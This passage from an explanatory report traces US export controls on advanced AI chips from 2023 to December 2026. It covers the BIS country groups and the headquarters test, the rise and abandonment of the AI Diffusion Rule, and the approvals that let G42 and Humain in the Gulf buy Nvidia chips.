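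BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule for AI chips to the new countries. Otherwise a chip made in Taiwan could have gone straight from the factory to Dubai without falling under American jurisdiction.

BIS applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for exports to Macau and the D:5 countries, including China. It presumed approval for the other added countries, except when the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, in which case it presumed denial. A Saudi university could therefore expect to get its chips, but BIS would first see the order, the quantity and the name of the user. BIS expected the revised requirements to produce only about 200 extra licence applications a year.

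Weaker chips were even easier to export. Under the new exception for Notified Advanced Computing, a seller could send data-centre chips from paragraph 3A090.b to Vietnam or Qatar without a licence or advance notice to BIS, as long as it had a written purchase order and the chips were not for a military user. To send them to China, the seller had to notify BIS first and wait up to 25 days.

BIS also made a temporary allowance for factories. Until the end of 2025, a plant in one of the newly added countries could keep packaging and testing AI chips without a licence if its ultimate parent was from elsewhere and the finished chips were for use outside the D countries. The chips also could not be for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Vietnam, for example, has large plants where foreign companies package and test chips. A Taiwanese-owned plant there could qualify, but a Vietnamese-owned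 one could not.

The rule was due to take effect on 17 November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the requirement for its most powerful data-centre chips applied immediately. Nvidia said that China and the other affected destinations had been providing 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. Most of that revenue probably came from China.

### What the old groups included and left out

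BIS used country groups that were decades old rather than drawing up a new list of countries through which chips were likely to reach China. A copy of the 2001 country table on the website cr.yp.to already lists Vietnam, Kazakhstan and all six Gulf monarchies in Country Group D.

D:1 is largely a remnant of Cold War controls on communist countries. The 2001 table still had Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Bulgaria and Romania in group D, and BIS removed them as they became American allies. Most of the other former Soviet republics stayed. Vietnam also stayed, even after the United States lifted its arms embargo in 2016. Although neither Mongolia nor Moldova was an obvious place to hide a large data centre, exports of AI chips to both came to require a licence because they were still in D:1.

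The Gulf states were in D:4 because the United States worried about missiles spreading in the Middle East. Friendly relations didn't get a country out of the group. Qatar hosts a major American air base, and President Biden designated it a major non-NATO ally in 2022, but from November 2023 exporters needed a licence to ship an H100 there, though not to Indonesia.

Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil were in none of the three D groups, and the 2001 table doesn't list them in group D either. Brazil has belonged to the Missile Technology Control Regime, the international arrangement for restricting missile exports, since 1995. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the official table, lists Singapore and Thailand in Country Group B along with Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Group B mainly makes some licence exceptions available and had no role in the chip controls.

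This selection was odd given how BIS described the problem. If the worry was countries with commercial ties to Chinese AI companies, Singapore was a much stronger candidate than Moldova. TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, had one of its two headquarters in Singapore. The description did fit parts of the Gulf, where Chinese companies were supplying technology and Chinese researchers were working at universities. But the UAE was listed because of missile concerns, and would have been listed even without any Chinese connection.

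BIS's approach was defensible. Exporters' compliance software already contained the groups, so they could apply the rule within weeks. BIS also avoided accusing individual governments of tolerating smuggling. And it had a separate measure for Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Singapore, which made it less urgent to require a licence for every buyer there. But that measure did nothing about a Singaporean or Malaysian intermediary that had no Chinese parent and sent its chips on to China. BIS reached the same conclusion about all five countries in November 2026.

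Because the chip rules use older country groups, diplomacy unrelated to chips also affects them. When BIS moved the UAE from Country Group D:4 to A:5 in July 2026, it cited the country's status as a "Major Defense Partner" and its support for American interests, including in Operation Epic Fury, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026). BIS then needed separate wording to keep requiring licences for AI chips.

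### Israel and Cyprus

Two countries in the D groups were exempt from the 2023 requirement because they were also in A:6. One was Israel, which is in D:4. Nvidia has thousands of employees there, and it specifically told investors that the new rule did not affect Israel. The other was Cyprus, which was in D:5 because of an American arms embargo imposed in 1987 to discourage an arms race on the divided island.

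The A:6 exclusion applies only to destinations, which leaves Cyprus in a stranger position than Israel. The 2023 preamble describes the headquarters test as covering companies headquartered in any D:5 country, with no exclusion for A:6. Under a literal reading, a Cypriot company in Nicosia would need a licence to receive an H100, but a German company's office there would not. Israeli companies didn't have this problem because Israel isn't in D:5. The result for Cyprus was probably a drafting accident, since none of BIS's reasons for the test concern Cyprus.

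### The headquarters test

Restricting exports by country alone would not stop a Chinese company from buying chips through a subsidiary in Frankfurt. BIS therefore introduced the headquarters test, which from 17 November 2023 applied to Chinese-owned buyers even in the closest allied countries. BIS reasoned that Chinese companies could otherwise set up cloud services or data centres abroad and continue to train their AI models there.

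The test depends on where a company is run, so a company can't avoid it by changing its legal address. Alibaba's parent company, for instance, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but headquartered in Hangzhou. The test is harder to apply if a Chinese founder moves a company's head office to Singapore but leaves most of the engineers in Beijing, or if a Chinese company owns exactly half of a joint venture. The Bureau of Industry and Security had not settled such questions when it issued the rule. It asked the public how to define a headquartered company and whether exporters could get the information needed to apply the definition.

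In practice, exporters have to check their customers themselves. Crowell & Moring (2026) advises them to trace who ultimately owns each customer, wherever the customer operates.

The test also depended only on who received the chips, so it did not cover renting. After the 2022 rule, one commenter had warned BIS that Chinese customers could move their work to rented computers in other countries, possibly even in the United States. BIS said it shared the concern and asked cloud companies what kind of rule they could comply with. It did not restrict such rentals until November 2026.

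### How the test got lost in the regulations

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to license exports of powerful AI chips worldwide, moved part of the headquarters test from section 744.23 of the EAR into the new worldwide licence requirement in section 742.6. The move covered the chips and servers in the .a paragraphs, such as the H100. A separate requirement for Chinese subsidiaries adds little if exports to every country need a licence.

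After BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, the only provision that settled whether an exporter could sell H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia was one that BIS was mostly not enforcing. BIS had never moved the test for the weaker chips in 3A090.b, so the rules on them were clearer than those on the chips that worried BIS most.

In its guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that the test still applied everywhere outside the United States, because the test dated from 2023 and the Bureau had suspended only what was new in 2025.

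The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) treats this as a change of policy and blames the Commerce Department for creating "the opening" in May 2025. BIS presented it as a clarification. The difference matters to anyone who sold chips to a Chinese subsidiary during that year, because those sales were violations unless the requirement had lapsed. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) accepts BIS's account but says industry confusion may have led companies to break the rules by accident. It adds that BIS's reference to voluntary self-disclosure, the procedure for reporting one's own violations, may be a sign of more enforcement to come.

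BIS has the stronger legal argument because its 2025 announcement concerned only new requirements. However, it could have said so in one sentence at the time but waited a year.

The timing of the guidance may have had something to do with Congress. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it appeared just after the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that BIS had never completed the required notice of its non-enforcement policy to Congress and the head of the office. According to Baker McKenzie, that failure did not affect the older licence requirements.

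The guidance put data centres that already had the chips at risk of violating General Prohibition 10 of the EAR, which forbids people to knowingly use, store or service an illegally exported item. Applied strictly, the rule could have forced operators to switch off their servers. BIS therefore said that "bona fide" operators who were otherwise following the rules could continue operating until further notice. Baker McKenzie notes that BIS did not define the term, which could cover several kinds of business. In the firm's view, operators still have to check their obligations when they take on new customers, add capacity or change their services.

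Someone then asked BIS whether the guidance covered only products in .a paragraphs. The question mattered because many AI servers fall under .z entries such as 5A002.z. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), published on 17 June, states that the guidance covers servers containing the most powerful chips, whichever of these entries they fall under.

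### A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company

Suppose a Shenzhen games company has a subsidiary in Singapore that orders servers with H100s for a data centre there. Neither company is on the Entity List or has military customers. The date determines whether the American seller needs a licence.

| Date of shipment | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | No | The destination controls cover only China |
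| December 2023 | Yes, with a presumption of denial | The ultimate parent has its headquarters in China |
| December 2025 | Yes, with a presumption of denial | The same, although the seller may believe that BIS has suspended the test |
| February 2026 | Yes, with a presumption of denial | The same, although BIS would now consider some exports of H100s to Shenzhen case by case |
| December 2026 | Yes | The parent's headquarters, and now also the destination |

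In December 2022 the sale was legal, but the subsidiary needed a licence to send the servers on to Shenzhen, because that would have been a reexport to China. The seller would have had little way of knowing if this happened, so BIS wanted to look at the buyer's parent before the servers left.

The February 2026 row follows from the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026), which relaxed the review policy for China itself but not for Chinese companies' sites abroad.

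By December 2026 the seller needs a licence for Singapore even if the buyer has no Chinese parent. The exemption for American-owned buyers doesn't help this subsidiary. The Bureau of Industry and Security still lists the headquarters test as an existing requirement.

If the subsidiary had rented the same servers from a Singaporean data-centre company in December 2023, the seller would not have needed a licence. The recipient would have been the data-centre company, and both it and its parent would have been headquartered in Singapore.

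## What was the AI Diffusion Rule, and why was it abandoned?

The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to any country, then exempted or limited each country according to how much the United States trusted it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule in January 2025, in the last week of President Biden's term. In May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule. BIS never enforced it, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026.

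### The three tiers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) applied to the chips (such as the H100) and servers in the .a paragraphs. It divided the world into three groups, which lawyers and journalists called tiers.

The top tier had 18 members besides the United States. Ten were among the European Union's 27 member states: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS gave two criteria for choosing them. The government had to have taken measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and the country had to have an "ecosystem" in which companies would use AI to advance security and foreign-policy interests shared with the United States. BIS did not publish an assessment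 of any country against these criteria.

The list didn't match the older Country Groups. Taiwan was on it despite being in A:6, the group for partners with narrower privileges. Poland, Portugal and India were not, although all three are in A:5.

The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the D:5 countries, for which BIS kept its presumption of denial. All remaining countries, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, were in the middle tier.

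A company in a top-tier country could buy any number of chips without a licence if its headquarters and ultimate parent were also in top-tier countries. It had to certify that it would get BIS's permission before passing the chips to outsiders or renting outsiders enough computing power to train a leading model. A Polish company's data centre in Frankfurt would have needed a licence because Poland was outside the top tier, though BIS would have presumed approval.

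### Limits for the middle tier

BIS gave every middle-tier country, from Iceland to India, the same allocation of 790 million in total processing performance (TPP) for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so this was enough for about 50,000 H100s, or about 22,000 of the newer B200s. BIS would presume approval until it had licensed that amount, then switch to a policy of denial. It could double a country's allocation if the government gave security assurances.

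Under an exception called Low Processing Performance, a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. That would have been enough for most universities and ordinary companies. But the exception covered only direct sales, and small customers often buy servers through distributors.

Larger buyers could apply to become a Validated End User, a status that lets an approved operator receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS had opened this status to data centres in October 2024, and the 2025 rule created two versions of it.

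Companies headquartered in the United States or another top-tier country were eligible for universal status. One approval let them build data centres anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries. Each company had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the top tier and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside that tier. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

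National status was open to companies headquartered anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries. Each company had its own allocation for each country where it operated. These are some of the limits, which rose every quarter until the start of 2027:

| Period | TPP per company, per country | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,583 million | 100,000 |
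| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,273 million | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

BIS estimated the size of the chip cluster that developers would need to train the most advanced models, and set the limits about 12 months behind that estimate. Several companies in one country could hold national status, and their chips would not count towards the country's allocation.

The rule also added the weights of the most advanced AI models to the Commerce Control List, in a new entry, 4E091. The entry covered models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, unless the developer had published the weights. It also excluded models weaker than the best published one, because anyone could already download something better.

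### What Malaysia or Poland could have imported

Malaysia and Poland were both in the middle tier. Before the rule, neither had needed a licence for H100s, except for Chinese-owned buyers and others caught by the end-user rules. These would have been the main routes:

| Route | Who could use it | Limit in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | A university or ordinary company | 1,700 per buyer per year |
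| Individual licences | Buyers without approved status | 50,000 for the whole country by the end of 2027, or 100,000 with government assurances |
| National status | A local data-centre company | 320,000 per company by 2027 |
| Universal status | An American or other top-tier company | 7% of the company's worldwide total |

If Malaysia had two companies with national status by 2027, each could have installed the equivalent of 320,000 H100s there. An American cloud company with universal status that owned the equivalent of a million H100s worldwide could have installed another 70,000, and other buyers could have shared the country's allocation of 50,000. The total would have been 760,000, not counting small orders.

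The country allocation therefore limited only imports by buyers without approved status, not Malaysia's total imports. But Malaysia could not have imported much more than the allocation without BIS's approval. Both kinds of status required an "intensive application process" that would involve other American agencies.

Poland faced the same limits, but the rule suited its position less well, because goods move from Germany to Poland without customs checks, as both belong to the EU. A German distributor sending H100s to Warsaw would have needed an American licence, because the shipment would have been a reexport from a top-tier country to a middle-tier one.

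### Why BIS wanted a worldwide rule

One reason for the rule was that smugglers divert chips through whichever countries are still uncontrolled. After BIS extended the controls in 2023, a smuggler could still order chips through Malaysia or Singapore. Requiring a licence for exports to every country would have left no uncontrolled country to order through. BIS would also have known where large numbers of chips were and who owned them.

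The Bureau of Industry and Security's evidence for a worldwide licence requirement was weaker than its argument. BIS cited press reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries, but the headquarters test had already required a licence for those subsidiaries since November 2023. A worldwide requirement would have been more useful against middlemen with no Chinese parent. BIS's decision in November 2026 to name five more countries, all of which it had left open in 2023, suggests that the concern about such middlemen was justified.

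BIS also argued that large clusters abroad were a security matter in themselves. It had designed its earlier controls to keep even small numbers of chips away from the Chinese military, but now it was worried about large numbers of chips in friendly countries. A company with a big enough cluster can train a leading model, and a thief who gets the weights can copy them and send them anywhere. BIS saw some risk of this even with a trusted operator in an allied country. Under the limits on universal status, the largest American companies would have kept most of their computing power in the United States and the top tier.

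### The objections

Nvidia attacked the rule on the day BIS announced it. Ned Finkle, its head of government affairs, called it a "regulatory morass" of more than 200 pages and complained that officials had drafted it in secret. The rule was complicated. A cloud company would have had to track its computing power by country, check where its customers had their headquarters and, for new sites, notify BIS 180 days before any chips arrived. BIS answered that the exceptions would let most trade continue largely unimpeded. That was probably true of direct sales to small buyers, but companies building large data centres would have faced much more paperwork.

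Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made a narrower objection in February 2025. He supported requiring secure data centres but wanted the Trump administration to remove the quantity limits on the middle tier, which included American allies such as Poland. Several governments complained too. BIS could reply that a middle-tier country could double its allocation and that its companies could apply for national status. But it had no good answer to Poland's complaint, because it never explained why Poland had failed the test that Spain had passed.

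Smith also predicted that countries worried about their supply of American chips would turn to China. This was unlikely in the short term, because China had few chips to sell. Jeffrey Kessler, by then the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them within China. Smith's argument is stronger over a longer period, because a company planning a data centre needs to know that it can still buy chips in five years, and BIS had set no allocations beyond 2027.

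The limits also rested on a forecast of how developers would train AI models. DeepSeek had just released V3, which competed with leading American models, but training it had taken only about a thirtieth of the rule's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The allocations counted chips the same way whether customers used them to train a model or to run one. BIS had promised to review the allocations every year and to consider better measures of a model's capabilities, so it could have corrected some of these problems.

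AI companies disagreed about the rule. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported it in April 2025 and wanted a lower limit on orders that needed no licence, because smugglers could use such orders. Nvidia dismissed Anthropic's examples of smuggling as "tall tales". Both companies had commercial interests at stake, because Nvidia sells the chips, while Anthropic buys computing power and competes with Chinese developers.

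### The announcement of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule and would replace it later. It called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), later found two versions of the announcement (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). In one, the Commerce Department had "announced" a rescission, and in the other it had "initiated" one. Neither version removed any of the rule's text from the regulations.

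Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three guidance documents that BIS issued with the announcement. One was a policy statement on using advanced chips to train AI models. Another advised companies on preventing diversion, including warning signs such as a customer whose data centre lacks the power to run the servers it has ordered. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, giving someone access to computing power could now be a warning sign that the exporter had to resolve before proceeding without a licence.

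The third document concerned Huawei's Ascend chips. BIS presumed that their production had broken American export rules, so anyone using them risked violating General Prohibition 10, the ban on dealing in illegally exported items. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note that the possible penalties included prison. Crowell & Moring wrote that the warning applied to people in any country and could extend to other powerful Chinese chips, and thought the presumption would be hard to overcome in practice. BIS issued the warning on the same day it gave up limits that might have pushed countries towards Huawei.

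### The draft for Malaysia and Thailand

In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule to restrict AI chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand because it suspected that companies there were passing chips on to China. The draft would also have formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. For a few months, companies headquartered in the United States and some friendly countries could have kept shipping chips to Malaysia and Thailand without a licence. The draft made allowances for factories in Southeast Asia that package chips.

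BIS never issued the draft, but it shows that the Trump administration was thinking of adding countries it suspected to the existing list rather than ranking every country. Sixteen months later, BIS required licences for exports to both countries.

### Eighteen months of uncertainty

Until BIS issued a new rule, exporters had to work out which parts of the old one still mattered. BIS had moved several older controls into the worldwide requirement, including the headquarters test and the licence requirement for sending H100s to places such as Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia. Taken literally, a promise not to enforce the worldwide requirement would have lifted those controls too. Morrison Foerster advised that the earlier controls on China, Russia and certain Middle Eastern countries remained, which is surely what BIS intended.

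BIS sent the White House a final rule for review on 26 February 2026 and had withdrawn it by 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In an earlier notice, BIS had said that it would rescind only "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule and create a more streamlined framework. The withdrawn rule was probably the proposal described in Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*, which reports that the Commerce Department proposed another tiered licensing system in March and dropped it little more than a week later, after American AI companies objected.

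In May, after Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for a ruling, GAO found that BIS should have sent Congress the non-enforcement policy it announced in 2025. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to Congress before it can take effect, and Congress can then vote to block it. The Commerce Department argued that it had only begun a process and told the public how it would use its discretion. GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not yet final, but it counted the non-enforcement policy as a rule because BIS had told its staff to stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule against anyone, with no draft or consultation to follow.

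GAO can't make an agency comply, and BIS continued as before, but the decision still created a risk for exporters. Pillsbury, a law firm, pointed out that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect and that the government has five years to bring a case. A company that had relied on the announcement would have a good defence, but Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule.

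Later that month an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" circulated in Washington, alleging that BIS had left Chinese companies free to buy the most advanced chips, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Two days later, on a Sunday, BIS published its guidance that the headquarters test still applied. Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, adds that officials then argued among themselves about whether their policy had created a gap.

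If there was a gap, some companies seem to have used it. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post report that Chinese companies had bought chips, possibly hundreds of thousands of them, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. That estimate comes from one unnamed source, so it is weak evidence of the scale.

### What BIS removed and what it kept

On 19 November 2026, BIS finally deleted the worldwide licence requirement, which was the basis for the country allocations. It also removed several licence exceptions and the entry for model weights. It restored to the regulations the licence requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and the five additional countries.

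The Morrison Foerster alert on the new rule identifies two important provisions that remain. One is Advanced Compute Manufacturing, an exception for companies that develop, make or store AI chips. Under the January 2025 text from BIS, it covers private companies that are located outside Macau and the D:5 countries, have no headquarters or ultimate parent there, and do not make the chips for customers there. They can't use the chips to train AI models. A privately owned Vietnamese packaging plant can qualify, although BIS had excluded Vietnamese-owned plants from its temporary allowance in 2023. The exception now also matters in Malaysia, where foreign companies package and test large numbers of chips.

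The other part of the Diffusion Rule that survived is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to extend that rule to each group of countries it added, but now it only has to add a licence requirement for the destination. BIS has also made that step easier by letting the Secretary of Commerce designate more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

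## How did the Gulf states go from diversion risk to approved buyers?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the chip controls to the Gulf in October 2023 because the chips might end up with Chinese users. By July 2026, G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose Chinese links had worried American intelligence agencies, could buy those chips without a licence. It had given up its Chinese suppliers and sold Microsoft a stake, and the Emirati government had promised large investments in the United States. The US has also approved a large purchase by Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, but exporters still need licences to ship there.

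### The worries about G42 and the Gulf

G42, created in 2018, runs data centres, a cloud business called Core42 and healthcare companies. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of the country's president.

Some of G42's Chinese connections were public. It used Huawei equipment. During the pandemic it built a Covid testing laboratory with the Chinese genetics company BGI and ran trials of a vaccine from the state-owned company Sinopharm. Its investment fund held shares in ByteDance.

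The more serious claims about G42 were allegations. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that the CIA and other agencies had warned that G42 could pass American technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese government. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List. He alleged that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was connected to companies that supported the Chinese military. G42 denied this, and BIS did not list it. The intelligence remains classified, so outsiders can't judge how strong it was.

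Washington also worried about Dubai, whose ports and free zones re-export goods across the region. BIS had put many Emirati trading companies on the Entity List for supplying Iran or Russia. Those cases mostly involved aircraft parts and electronic components, so they showed that controlled goods could be diverted through the UAE but not that AI servers had been.

A third concern was that Chinese developers might use chips that never left the Gulf. King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, for example, had built an Arabic language model called AceGPT with two research institutions in Shenzhen. This was open, published academic research. But if BIS licensed chips for a Saudi university, it would not necessarily know which foreign colleagues were using them.

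Arnold & Porter's *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026) calls the UAE's export status before July 2026 a "mixed signal", because the United States treated a close security partner as a serious diversion risk.

### Microsoft's investment

The UAE had already tried working with both the United States and China. In 2021 it suspended talks on buying American F-35 fighter jets, partly because Washington wanted restrictions on its use of Huawei's networks. Two years later G42 needed Nvidia's chips and could not get the same performance from a Chinese supplier. In December 2023 Xiao told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because "we cannot work with both sides." In February 2024 G42's fund said it had sold its Chinese holdings, including ByteDance.

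Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its applications on Microsoft's cloud. The New York Times reported that the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, had helped negotiate the terms and that G42 had agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its operations.

Microsoft and G42 also signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they had worked out with both governments, though neither government signed it. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London, so Washington would not have to rely on Emirati courts. Microsoft could therefore enforce the promises, but it was also responsible for policing a company in which it had invested $1.5 billion.

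Republican committee chairmen asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42 before the partnership went further. They had some reason to ask, because most of the public evidence that G42 had cut its Chinese ties came from G42 and from officials who wanted the deal.

BIS started with a facility in the UAE that Microsoft would run. Axios reported in December 2024 that BIS had licensed chips for it. Microsoft had to keep out anyone from a country under a US arms embargo and anyone connected to the Entity List.

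### Pre-approved data centres

On 30 September 2024 BIS generalised this approach by offering Validated End User status to data centres, so that an approved operator's suppliers would not need a licence for each shipment. Operators in many countries could apply, but the programme appealed most in the Gulf, where companies wanted to build large data centres and licence applications were moving slowly.

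An applicant had to disclose:

- who owned it, and any ties to companies in arms-embargoed countries
- its current and expected customers
- its physical security and cybersecurity, including how it controlled remote access
- its suppliers of network equipment

Officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy reviewed the application together. BIS could also require assurances from the host government. After approval, the operator had to report to BIS twice a year and allow American officials to inspect the site.

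These conditions covered more of the risk than an ordinary licence condition against re-export. An inspector could check the number of servers against the records and then ask who was using them. But the AI Diffusion Rule replaced the programme after three and a half months, and the Trump administration chose to negotiate directly with the Gulf governments.

### The agreements of May 2025

President Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE in May 2025, the same week BIS said it would drop the Diffusion Rule. Saudi Arabia had just set up Humain, a company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. Nvidia announced that it would sell Humain 18,000 of its newest chips, the first of several hundred thousand planned.

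The UAE agreed to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the campus will be the largest such facility outside the United States. G42 is developing the first large cluster there, the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE, with Nvidia and other American companies.

Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would receive a fifth, and American companies operating in the UAE the rest. The White House said the UAE had agreed to bring its national-security rules closer to American ones and to prevent diversion. It would also invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

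The last condition gave the administration an answer to critics who said the country was sending its computing power abroad, though it did nothing to stop diversion. It also gave the Commerce Department something to bargain over. In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the chip deal had stalled because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the Emirati investments settled first.

American operators didn't have to wait as long as G42. Smith wrote in November 2025 that Microsoft had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. In September the Trump administration had licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, to be supplied as newer GB300s, based on stricter safeguards.

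### The authorisations for G42 and Humain

On 19 November 2025, while the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, was visiting Washington, the Commerce Department approved sales to the two Gulf companies themselves. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* limits each company to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s.

The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Even if each one is only as powerful as a B200, 35,000 of them have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 1.26 billion, equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. That is well above the 790 million country allocation the UAE would have had under the AI Diffusion Rule.

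The department required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but its statement doesn't list them, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies must identify every renter, how often they must report or whether American officials can inspect the servers. BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about the requirements when it announced the approvals, and said it would monitor compliance. G42 said it would meet the requirements through its "Regulated Technology Environment", a system for controlling and recording who uses the chips.

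The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the approvals as part of a policy of "Compute Diplomacy" and as a regulatory precedent. They set a precedent in at least one respect, because both buyers were Gulf companies rather than American companies operating in the Gulf. On the day of the approvals, the UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, linked the authorisation to Emirati spending on American data centres, energy and chip factories (Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*).

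The companies' plans far exceed the quantities the Commerce Department announced in November 2025. Hours before the announcement, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times its limit.

| Buyer | Number of chips | What the number represents |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, in the UAE | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | Installed by November 2025 |
| Microsoft, in the UAE | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s | Licensed in September 2025 |
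| G42 | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | Authorised in November 2025 |
| Humain | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | Authorised in November 2025 |
| Humain | 600,000 | Purchases planned as of November 2025 |
| Humain | About 27,000 | Deployment with Nvidia planned from late 2026 |

### Licence-free chips for the UAE

The United States moved the UAE to Country Group A:5 in July 2026. The UAE is the group's only member outside the multilateral export control regimes, through which governments coordinate what they restrict (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Saudi Arabia is not in the group.

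Because BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips for most Emirati buyers, the list of exempt recipients matters more than the new group. The list in the Federal Register has three parts:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces but not state-owned companies
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries
- G42 and Core42

The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. By then they must "become U.S. companies" or apply to keep their status. BIS doesn't explain what becoming a U.S. company would involve. They could perhaps move their headquarters or sell control to an American owner, but either would be an extraordinary step for a company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser.

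As Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* notes, the approval is limited in other ways. G42 and Core42 can receive chips without a licence, but not the military and other goods that the American companies can receive under the Strategic Trade Authorization exception. MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company, is not on the list, and BIS promised only to "favorably review" licence applications involving it.

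Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which helped review applications for pre-approved data centres, have no stated role.

BIS expects the rule to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year, but one application can cover tens of thousands of chips. Each application also gives officials a chance to object. Licences for G42 had been contentious inside the government because the company might serve Chinese customers, and a former Commerce official told Freifeld that there would no longer be an opportunity for that debate.

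The rule doesn't attach the November 2025 security and reporting requirements to new licence-free shipments. The governments' confidential agreements may contain similar duties, and end-use controls still apply. But BIS had described the requirements as a condition of the approvals, so it is strange that the rule contains no equivalent.

BIS cited the UAE's help in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. It also cited the UAE's export controls, calling the country a regional leader in the field, and mentioned the BIS export control officers there, who work with local authorities to stop smugglers from using the UAE's ports and airports. It gave no figures on inspections or diverted chips to show that the risk had fallen since 2023.

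Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, responded to the rule's critics later that month, calling some of the commentary "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

### The position in December 2026

It is unclear how many of the chips authorised for G42 and Humain have arrived. Hancock reports that Humain and Nvidia announced plans in October 2026 to install about 27,000 processors, which would use up to 84 megawatts. The first phase was due to start in the last quarter of 2026, with larger deployments from mid-2027. Humain also plans a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's company xAI.

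At Humain's ratio of power to chips, 35,000 chips would need about 110 megawatts, roughly a tenth of Stargate UAE's capacity. Filling the whole Abu Dhabi campus would take about 1.6 million chips. The November 2025 authorisation was therefore only a start for G42, whose licence-free status matters much more.

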